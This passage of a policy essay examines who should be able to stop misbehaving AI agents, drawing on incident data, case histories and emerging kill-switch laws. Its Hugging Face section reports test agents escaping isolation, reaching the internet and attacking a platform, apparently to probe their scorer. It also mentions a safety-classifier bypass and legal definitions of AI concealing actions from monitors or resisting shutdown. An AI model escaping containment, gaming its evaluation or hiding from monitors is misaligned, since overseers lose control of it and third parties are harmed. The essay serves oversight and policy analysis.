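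At the hospital, the agent's response can show whether the hold was enough. Suppose the agent splits a held payment into smaller ones or tries to reach the unknown account through an established supplier. If a compromised agent is five times as likely as a sound one to do this, the probability of a compromise rises from 8.7 per cent to about 32 per cent, and the technician should suspend the agent. Any behaviour that is at least 2.2 times as likely from a compromised agent raises the probability to the 17.2 per cent line. The hospital can list such behaviours in the technician's instructions in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an operator and its counterparties also agree by contract, before any trigger occurs, that the operator will narrow an agent's scope instead of revoking it where a full stop would cause significant loss. The contract should list the exceptions, so that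 a supplier expecting a mild restriction isn't surprised by a suspension.

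## Who should be able to order an override

The hospital can list in advance the behaviours that justify suspending its purchasing agent, but someone still has to act on the list. At 02:10 the technician is able to stop the agent, the sleeping buyer may know that it should be stopped, and the head of procurement has the authority to stop it, so the agent keeps placing orders until the three of them reach one another.

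Bucci and Lu distinguish an agent's ability to do something from its legitimate right to do it. The same distinction applies to those who stop agents. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but that doesn't entitle it to close the customer's business. Perez argues that agentic AI separates ability from right to an unusual degree. The party with legal authority may lack the technical means to intervene, the party that sees the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from the system may have no reason to act.

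Lawmakers have not settled who should decide. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should activate the kill switch when a company's software has AI built into it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls the question of who activates it "dangerously unclear".

### What stopped harmful AI systems in the past

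Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his questions and coded the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read a summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything else could have stopped it. Perez fixed the rules for resolving disagreements before he applied them to the whole set, and he decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

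In 972 of those cases, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The case counts as unstopped, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

The system was stopped in 241 incidents. Companies withdrew 76 systems, government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical stop inside the system worked in only 32 cases. Most stops therefore depended on an organisation that could decide to act.

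For the unstopped incidents, the models also recorded what was missing. They found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 506 cases the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or make someone else use them. US courts, for example, kept using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, for years after researchers and litigants had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending it. In 126 cases someone would have had to build the technology first. In the remaining 340, a stop was available but nobody used it.

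The kind of harm made a large difference. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal authority in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm, 90 per cent of societal harm and 83 per cent of informational harm, but only 20 per cent of physical harm. The system's degree of autonomy mattered too. Perez reports how often systems of each kind were stopped and what was missing when a stop was absent, and together these figures account for every incident:

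| Outcome | System without autonomy | System that assists a person's decision | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something stopped it | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technical means were missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic cases that nobody stopped, someone had a usable stop and did not use it. Building more stop controls would not have helped in those cases. Perez emphasises that agentic systems mostly lack the technical capacity for a stop, but this was true of only the other 35 cases.

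There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The database contains reported harms, so it is unlikely to include stops that prevented harm, and the 80 per cent figure can't serve as a general failure rate. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent, and the distinction between an unused stop and a missing one depends on that second judgment. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five. The share of cases classed as legal gaps depends on his decision to include harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, although he also notes that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible.

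The evidence is even weaker for purchasing agents. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. The study is good evidence that authority and willingness can fail as well as technology, but it can't show which fails most often when an agent places orders.

### What each candidate can cut and what it knows

Eight kinds of people, organisations or devices could plausibly stop the hospital's agent. They differ most in what they can see.

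| Candidate | What it can cut | What it knows | How fast it acts | What it gains or loses by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's tools, payments and program | The agent's purpose and the approved suppliers | Minutes, if someone is awake | Avoids the loss but bears the disruption |
| Relying party | Its own acceptance of the agent | The orders it receives | Seconds | Avoids a dispute but may lose a sale |
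| Issuer | The credential, wherever suppliers check it | Whether its own keys are safe | Seconds, plus the exposure window | Protects its name but may lose a customer |
| Model developer | The model's output, for one customer or all | Flaws in the model and patterns across customers | Minutes, once it decides | Limits its blame but loses revenue |
| Infrastructure provider | Servers and network connections | Traffic, but rarely its purpose | Minutes | Ends abuse but may harm other customers |
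| Regulator | Whatever it can lawfully order others to cut | Reports from many firms | Usually days | Protects the public but answers for a mistaken order |
| Automatic monitor | Whatever the operator has connected to it | The signals its designers chose | Under a second | Nothing itself; the operator pays for its errors |
| Bystander | At most a physical control | What happens in front of them | Seconds | Helps others but risks embarrassment or a fine |

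The operator has the best claim to decide about its own agent because it knows what the agent is for and bears the consequences of overriding wrongly or failing to override. But its judgment depends partly on the developer. A hospital can't inspect the model behind its agent and has to rely on the developer's account of it, whereas an airline, as Perez notes, keeps engineers and flight data and can challenge the aircraft's manufacturer. The hospital can at least know which agents it runs. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that firms list their agents and divide them into small groups, each with an identity whose access they can revoke.

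A supplier can protect itself by refusing the next order, so it needs no power over the hospital's agent. Its right to refuse is less certain when the agent acts for a customer with a contract, or when the supplier's service is open to the public. American courts have dealt with this mainly in disputes over programs that collect data from websites, and Perez expects arguments about blocking AI agents to begin with those cases. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), technical blocks failed to keep a program out, and the court granted an injunction. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the same legal theory to electronic messages that neither damaged nor impaired the recipient's computers. LinkedIn's attempt to block the data company hiQ led to more than five years of litigation before LinkedIn won on its contract terms and the parties settled. A supplier would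 be wise to write into its contract with the hospital that it may refuse any order it reasonably suspects, without first proving a fault.

The model developer often knows a model's capabilities first and most fully, but it also has money and reputation at stake in keeping the model running. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's legal duties. The original developer may still run the model, so, as Perez points out, the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop the system.

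An infrastructure provider can act without understanding the agent, which helps against an obvious attack but is dangerous when the case is doubtful. The provider also controls only part of what an agent needs. The model, tools, servers and electricity usually have different "intervention owners", as Feldgoise and colleagues call them, and none of these owners can be sure of stopping everything alone.

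Companies sometimes cooperate voluntarily, as antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers did against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left. Perez therefore proposes that the parties agree on a binding interruption plan before anyone deploys the agent. The EU's AI Act has no such plan. It sets out the order in which deployers, providers and authorities must tell one another about a risk, but requires none of them to confirm that the system has stopped running.

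A regulator can see patterns that one hospital can't, such as the same fault at ten hospitals, but it usually learns of them too late to help in a single night's emergency. The AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident. In two days, the hospital's agent would place 5,760 orders at its present pace. Regulators are better suited to harms that affect several operators, and public law determines what they may order.

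An automatic monitor is fast enough, and designers should sometimes let it overrule people. Certified flight-control systems can take control from the crew to keep an aircraft within safe limits. But software also contributed to the two crashes that led regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic monitor should therefore have only the mildest power that works. At the hospital, that would be the hold on payments to new accounts, which a person can lift in the morning.

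The case for letting bystanders order an override is strongest when the agent controls physical equipment. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. He proposes that the law require such equipment to have a marked manual control that anyone can use without credentials. The purchasing agent poses no comparable danger that a passer-by could see, but a warehouse worker may notice a strange delivery. Under California's refinery rules, adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The hospital could similarly let any nurse, supplier or warehouse worker send a warning that the technician has to answer.

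### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 the operator, OpenAI, knew less about an attack by its own agents than the victim, Hugging Face, did. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced, and had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents communicated through a shared store of software components that OpenAI intended them only to read. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the investigation that Perez cites, they seemed to attack mainly to find out how their automated scorer worked.

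Hugging Face's security team, with the help of its own agents, detected the activity and stopped it on the company's systems. The team was able and entitled to do this because the intruders were using the company's own infrastructure, and it didn't need to know who had sent them. IT Brew quotes similar advice from Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, who recommends that firms control the agents they run and use familiar defences, such as attack detection, against everyone else's.

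This defence protected only Hugging Face's own systems. The agents' programs were running on someone else's computers, so Hugging Face could not have stopped them from attacking another platform. OpenAI could have shut them down, but it didn't trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days later. A legal right to order the attacker to stop would not have helped Hugging Face during those days, because it didn't know who the attacker was.

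A rule that leaves the decision to the operator would have failed here, so a relying party needs a right to refuse an agent without the operator's agreement and without knowing who the operator is. Identifiers carried by agents help trace honest ones, but an agent that has escaped its test environment may not present its identifier. The company that hosts the agent's program may still know which customer is paying for the server. A staffed emergency contact at each large hosting company and AI developer could therefore speed up identification, provided that the victim can share its evidence without revealing its customers' data.

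Perez also notes that someone could have interrupted the agents at their shared message channel, which his list of six sites had omitted. Cutting the channel would probably not have stopped an agent already inside Hugging Face, but could have made it harder for hundreds of others to join.

### DigiNotar and the withdrawal of trust from an issuer

Sometimes the issuer itself is the problem. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to create at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran.

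DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about but missed the one for Google, and it didn't tell the public. The company knew about the intrusion and could revoke certificates, but it also had the most to lose from admitting the breach publicly. At the end of August an Iranian user reported a warning from his browser, and within days Google, Mozilla and Microsoft moved to make their products reject DigiNotar's certificates. They didn't need consent from DigiNotar or a court, because each company controlled what its own software accepted.

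The response was fast because a few browser makers decide for almost everyone who uses the web, whereas the hospital's suppliers would have to act one by one. If most suppliers used the same ordering platform, it could decide for them, but it could also cut off an innocent issuer just as quickly.

The Dutch government was slower to stop trusting DigiNotar because it depended on the company. Government websites and online services used DigiNotar certificates from a separate branch, which the government first believed to be safe and Mozilla initially exempted from its block. When an outside investigation could no longer support that belief, the government withdrew its trust on 3 September and took over the running of the company. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give Dutch organisations time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

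The delay was defensible because blocking the certificates at once could have disrupted public services, but it left Dutch users exposed for longer. It shows why the party that depends most on an issuer shouldn't be the only one to decide whether others may stop trusting it. A hospital that gets all its agents' credentials from one issuer would face the same pressure to ask for an exemption, which it can reduce by arranging a second issuer in advance and practising the switch.

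### Stopping powers that people leave unused

Pilots have the ability, knowledge and right to abandon an unstable landing approach, yet they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases. Ability and clear authority are evidently not enough to ensure that people act. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

At Davis station in Somerville in February 2026, the riders who passed a man trapped by an escalator could have stopped it, since the marked stop button was next to them and anyone may press it. According to press reports that Perez cites, two of them briefly tried to pull him free, but neither pressed the button. The Boston transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders that they may press it. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign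 worked, especially as the February death was widely reported, but telling people that they have a power takes little effort.

A person may also fail to act because they misread what they see. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, signalled high pressure in its equipment. Control-room staff blamed a common, long-standing condensation problem, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Four workers died. The hospital's technician could make the same mistake with an agent that often raises false alarms.

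The operator can reduce these failures by changing what happens when nobody decides. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required a driver who heard a warning detonator to stop, then proceed cautiously, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The hospital's monitor could likewise place the hold on new payments automatically if nobody answers an alarm within two minutes. A compromised agent could place four orders totaling $20,000 in that time, compared with $600,000 in an hour. If the technician cancels the hold, the system can require a written reason, so that leaving the agent alone takes as much effort as stopping it.

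Perez describes proposals to build this default into the processors that run AI models, so that a processor would stop unless someone periodically renewed its authorisation. This would deal with inaction, but every missed renewal would cause a shutdown, and someone would still have to decide what evidence to require for renewal.

Whoever has the power to order an override must be able to use it. Perez cites a review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that such policies legitimize systems by relying on oversight that people can't perform. Other scholars call a person who takes the blame without having control a "liability sponge". If the hospital makes the technician responsible for stopping the agent, it should give the technician a tested control, authority to act at night without confirmation, and protection from blame for an honest mistake.

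### Dividing the power

Giving many people the power to stop an agent makes it more likely that someone is available. Suppose that five employees can each place the payment hold, and that each answers an alarm promptly half the time. If they respond independently, at least one answers in 97 per cent of cases. If the hospital requires two of the five to agree, the chance that enough of them answer falls to 81 per cent. The real difference may be larger or smaller, because colleagues tend to sleep at the same time.

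Wide access also invites misuse. In 2018 one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. A railway can tolerate delays of that size. The number of people who can use a power should depend on how much harm a mistaken use does. If 20 hospital employees each made one mistake a year, the mistakes would cost $100,000 if they were holds ($5,000 each) and $600,000 if they were full suspensions ($30,000 each). The hospital can therefore let many people place a hold, but it should limit full suspension to the technician on duty and a few senior staff.

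Several people with the same power may each assume that someone else will act, as perhaps happened at Davis station. The hospital should name one person who must respond to each alarm and let the others step in if that person doesn't.

A second approval protects against a hasty decision or a stolen password, but it takes time. If finding the second person takes ten minutes, a compromised agent can place another 20 orders, worth $100,000 in total. At an 8.7 per cent probability of compromise, the average cost of the delay is $8,700 per alarm. If the technician alone can place the hold first, and the hold prevents 80 per cent of the loss, the average falls to about $1,700. Requiring two people therefore costs much less when it applies only to the broader step, after one person has placed the hold.

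It is better to require a second approval for restarting the agent than for stopping it. An attacker with one employee's password can disrupt purchasing by stopping the agent. If the same password also lets the attacker restart it, the hospital loses the protection that stopping the agent provides. Staff can usually wait ten minutes to restart the agent, unless a ward urgently needs supplies.

Each additional person who can order an override is another person an attacker can impersonate. Perez argues that a stop command needs a check on who issued it and whether that person may order that particular step. The check has to run outside the agent, because otherwise the agent could decide for itself whether a valid order binds it.

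Political theorists have studied a further division, in which one body declares an emergency and another exercises the powers. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino trace it to the Roman Republic, where the Senate judged that a crisis required a dictator, a consul appointed him, and he served for at most six months. This makes it harder for someone to invent a crisis to gain power. The hospital could similarly have the security team declare that an alarm is serious enough for emergency steps, and have the finance department, which controls payments, carry them out. A security manager who wanted to sabotage purchasing would then need finance staff to cooperate. At 02:10, however, this division brings back the delay of two-person approval.

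Bruce Ackerman's proposal for constitutional emergencies deals with the delay by letting the executive act first. It could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. After that it would need a majority in the legislature to continue for two or three months, then 60 per cent for the next renewal, then 70, then 80. An emergency therefore couldn't become permanent merely because nobody ended it.

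The same idea needs a change to work for agents. Ordinary law returns when a government's emergency powers lapse, and Ackerman regards that as the safe state, but a compromised agent may return to work when its suspension lapses. The hospital could instead let the technician's suspension of the agent fall back to the payment hold after, say, four hours, unless the head of procurement confirms it. Keeping the agent fully suspended for more than a few days could also require the agreement of the wards that depend on it.

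The power to stop an agent should last as long as the agent can do harm, even though each use of that power should have a time limit. Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading platform, shows what can go wrong when the power itself expires. It lets a small emergency group pause its older type of trading pools, but only for a fixed period after a pool starts. The limit protects customers from a group that could otherwise freeze their money at will. On 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a flaw and took, by most estimates, more than $100 million. Balancer paused the affected pools it still could, but many had been running for years and nobody could pause them any longer.

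## Government emergency orders against AI systems

Everyone discussed so far who might stop the hospital's purchasing agent could see some of what it was doing. A government that orders a company to stop a model usually knows nothing about the hospital. Its order goes through the model's developer and affects every customer of the model, including the hospital. In June 2026 the US government gave such an order without a law written for the purpose, and American legislators have since proposed several such laws.

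### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had built a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and reason about biology and chemistry, well enough to help both defenders and attackers. Perez describes how the company released it in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, was the same model with classifiers that screened requests and diverted any that touched cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

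Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company could not separate those users from the rest, so everyone lost access. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, and Perez's account of its terms relies on Anthropic's statement and press reports.

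If the hospital's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that day even though no monitor had flagged it. This would have happened even if the hospital were American, because Anthropic could not tell whether the buyer using the system was a US citizen.

The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way to bypass the safeguards. This was a serious reason, because the classifiers made Fable 5 safe enough for the public, and anyone who got past them might gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few vetted organisations. An attacker could have used those abilities before an inquiry finished. The government may have had a good reason not to disclose a specific finding, since details of a working bypass would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why it didn't state the legal basis.

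Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that no harm had occurred, and that other public models offered comparable capability. The absence of harm is the weakest objection, because an emergency order is supposed to come before the harm. The point about other models is much stronger if true, because attackers who lost Fable 5 could have switched to one of them and the order would have prevented little, however dangerous the capability. The narrowness of the bypass also matters, since a narrow flaw calls for a narrow remedy. Outsiders can't settle whether the bypass was narrow or other models were comparable without the evidence.

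Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed. Executive Order 14,409, which the president had signed a week earlier, recognised the risks of frontier models and agents but didn't specify who could order a halt. Its section on giving the government early access to models expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. When OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model later that month at the government's request, it did so under protest and under voluntary agreements.

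Using export law also made the order broader than its purpose required. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so the directive restricted access by nationality, although an American could have used the bypass just as easily. A rule aimed at the bypass might not have affected most customers. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass and had restored access for everyone by 1 July.

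### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced a bill that would give the government a dedicated power to issue emergency orders against AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The hospital would have no duties because it does not sell access to an AI system, but the developer of the model behind its agent might.

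Every covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things: stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
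- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without authorisation.

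If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the department direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

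Perez calls this the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It is also the only proposal he found that requires a company to preserve evidence when it shuts the system down. Without that requirement, a shutdown could destroy records that the later inquiry needs.

The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that just meets the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum penalty is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and such a company might choose to pay it for a few days. The government can impose the penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, though the Attorney General could also go to court, even before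 a violation.

### Would the bill have covered the cases that prompted it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic's models and to the escape of OpenAI's agents that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill probably would not have permitted an order in either case.

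In the case of Fable 5, someone had demonstrated a bypass, but the model hadn't resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had shown any damage. The definition of loss of control that Brown University researchers borrow from the research organisation RAND excludes misuse by a human operator. The government could argue that a model which helps an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but that reading would make every misuse a loss of control. If the people who demonstrated the bypass were doing organised testing, the exclusion for structured testing might also apply.

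The revenue rule is also unclear, because the bill counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If this means each model separately, Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it didn't exist, and the law would not cover any new model during the months when its flaws are least understood. If it means all of a company's large models together, the law would cover a big developer from a new model's first day. The Secretary has to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and could settle the question then.

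The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach, because an occurrence counts as an incident only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its flaws). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this question because the breach began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI and involved a model the company hadn't released. One answer is that the agents left the test when they broke out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was still running.

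Tests should be excluded because developers deliberately check whether their models will resist a shutdown, and they might check less often if each discovery could lead to an order. California's existing safety law, SB 53, has a more precise exclusion. Its duty to report a model that deceives its developer doesn't apply within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not an escape from the test environment, so with a similar phrase the federal bill might still count the escape as an incident. Stating that the exclusion ends once a system acts outside the test environment would be clearer still.

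Some of the bill's supporters also suggest that the government could act earlier than the text allows. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". His group's own summary, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, is closer to the text because it describes a shutdown order after a serious incident has occurred. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only when listing what the Secretary must consider in writing rules about companies' shutdown capability. A company might therefore have to be able to slow its model on evidence of a credible risk, but the Secretary couldn't order it to do so until an incident had happened.

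How soon the Secretary can act depends on the kind of incident. If economic damage were the only trigger, the hospital's agent, spending $10,000 a minute, would take almost seven days to reach $100 million. The other three kinds require no damage. For example, a model that hides one action from its monitor has already caused a covered incident, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The requirement that an incident "has occurred" therefore mostly excludes dangers from people misusing a model, or from a weakness that researchers have found but nobody has yet exploited.

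The bill is very broad in another respect. A loss-of-control scenario has no minimum level of harm, so an agent that misunderstood an instruction and pursued the wrong goal could qualify. The only real limit on the response is that it must be proportionate to the incident. In the threshold calculation, the Secretary has to consider *H*, the loss that acting now prevents, but not *C*, the harm from a needless stop. The bill mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only among the considerations for the capability rules. An order could therefore be proportionate to a grave incident and still do more harm than good, for example if hundreds of hospitals depended on the model at the time. Amending the emergency clause to require the Secretary to weigh the harm from stopping the model would correct this.

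### Other American proposals

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. His prospects may then improve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers and that Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

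The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same day, would let the government act earlier, without waiting for an incident. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". But the power concerns development, so it is unclear how far it would help against an agent already running at a customer's site.

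Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then the sponsors were divided. Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan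 committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

Paul's worry is reasonable for a mandate that doesn't say which systems count as advanced. It applies less to the House bill, whose thresholds exclude most software. Even under the bill, though, shutting down a covered model would also stop programs that run on it, such as a prescription program.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of these proposals that deals mainly with agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to produce guidance on discovering agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding whether their use is acceptable. It would not give anyone the power to order an agent stopped. A hospital that followed the guidance would at least know which agents it was running and who had built them, and an emergency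 order can't be narrow without that information.

California's order of 18 September is also preparatory. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) explains that the order imposed no kill switch and gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether one is feasible. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), an independent organisation would keep verifying that the switch works, which is a useful addition to what the federal bills propose. The state would also add loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of critical safety incidents, which would avoid the doubt about testing in the federal bill. The order asks for recommendations on how to change state law, so new legal duties for companies would need further steps.

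### Stopping powers already in law

Outside the United States several governments already have some power of this kind. The table sets these laws beside the American proposals.

| Measure | Who may order or carry out a stop | What permits it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred | In a House committee |
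| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgment | Failed to pass by unanimous consent on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Announced on 9 September, with no bill introduced a week later |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Signed on 18 September |
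| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | The deployer and its human overseers | Reason to consider that a risk exists | Enacted, with duties that apply in stages |
| EU AI Act, article 79 | National market authorities | A finding that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Enacted, with duties that apply in stages |
| Korea's informatization act, article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Enacted in 2020 |
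| Vietnam's AI law, article 12 | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend a suspect system. Perez points out that no public authority may use the button. Article 79 instead lets national authorities decide whether the product may stay on the market. An authority can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and must act itself if the operator doesn't. Three weeks may be fast for taking a product off the market, but it would be too slow to help the hospital at 02:10, which would depend on its own staff or the agent's provider.

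Korea's law looks better suited to emergencies. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. The official doesn't have to wait for an incident. But the same article only lets the minister for science recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a shutdown function that the company never had to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no institution prepared to use it, could work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only an order to stop or correct a violation, which the minister can issue after an investigation.

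Perez thinks Vietnam's law allocates these responsibilities more completely than any other national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension when necessary, without first showing that the company failed to act. The law otherwise exempts older systems for 12 or 18 months, but the state can ask for their suspension during that time if it finds that they risk causing serious harm.

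### Forty instruments and seven binding duties

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law. As of July 2026, several countries, including the United Kingdom, had no binding AI statute.

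The proportion depends on how one counts. Perez counts 13 very similar statutes on companion chatbots from twelve American states separately. If they counted as one, the figure would be seven out of 28. Several of the others are voluntary, so one would not expect them to impose binding duties. But his definition of a stopping requirement is broad. He includes California's act because a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the label that marks content as AI-made, although the system keeps running for everyone else. He also includes China's 2023 rules, which let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct illegal content, though this too has little to do with a system out of control.

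Of the seven provisions, only those in the EU, Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a system in operation, and only one applies to the general-purpose models on which agents run. That provision, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine grows with the company, unlike the American bill's daily penalty.

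The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or halting development, or withholding a model from release, but none commits the company to building models that it can interrupt while they run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and executives of six technology companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

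Perez found no instrument in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, their processors or the electricity supply. But a government might still try to stop a system at those points when the company can't or won't.

### Why cutting the power would be slow

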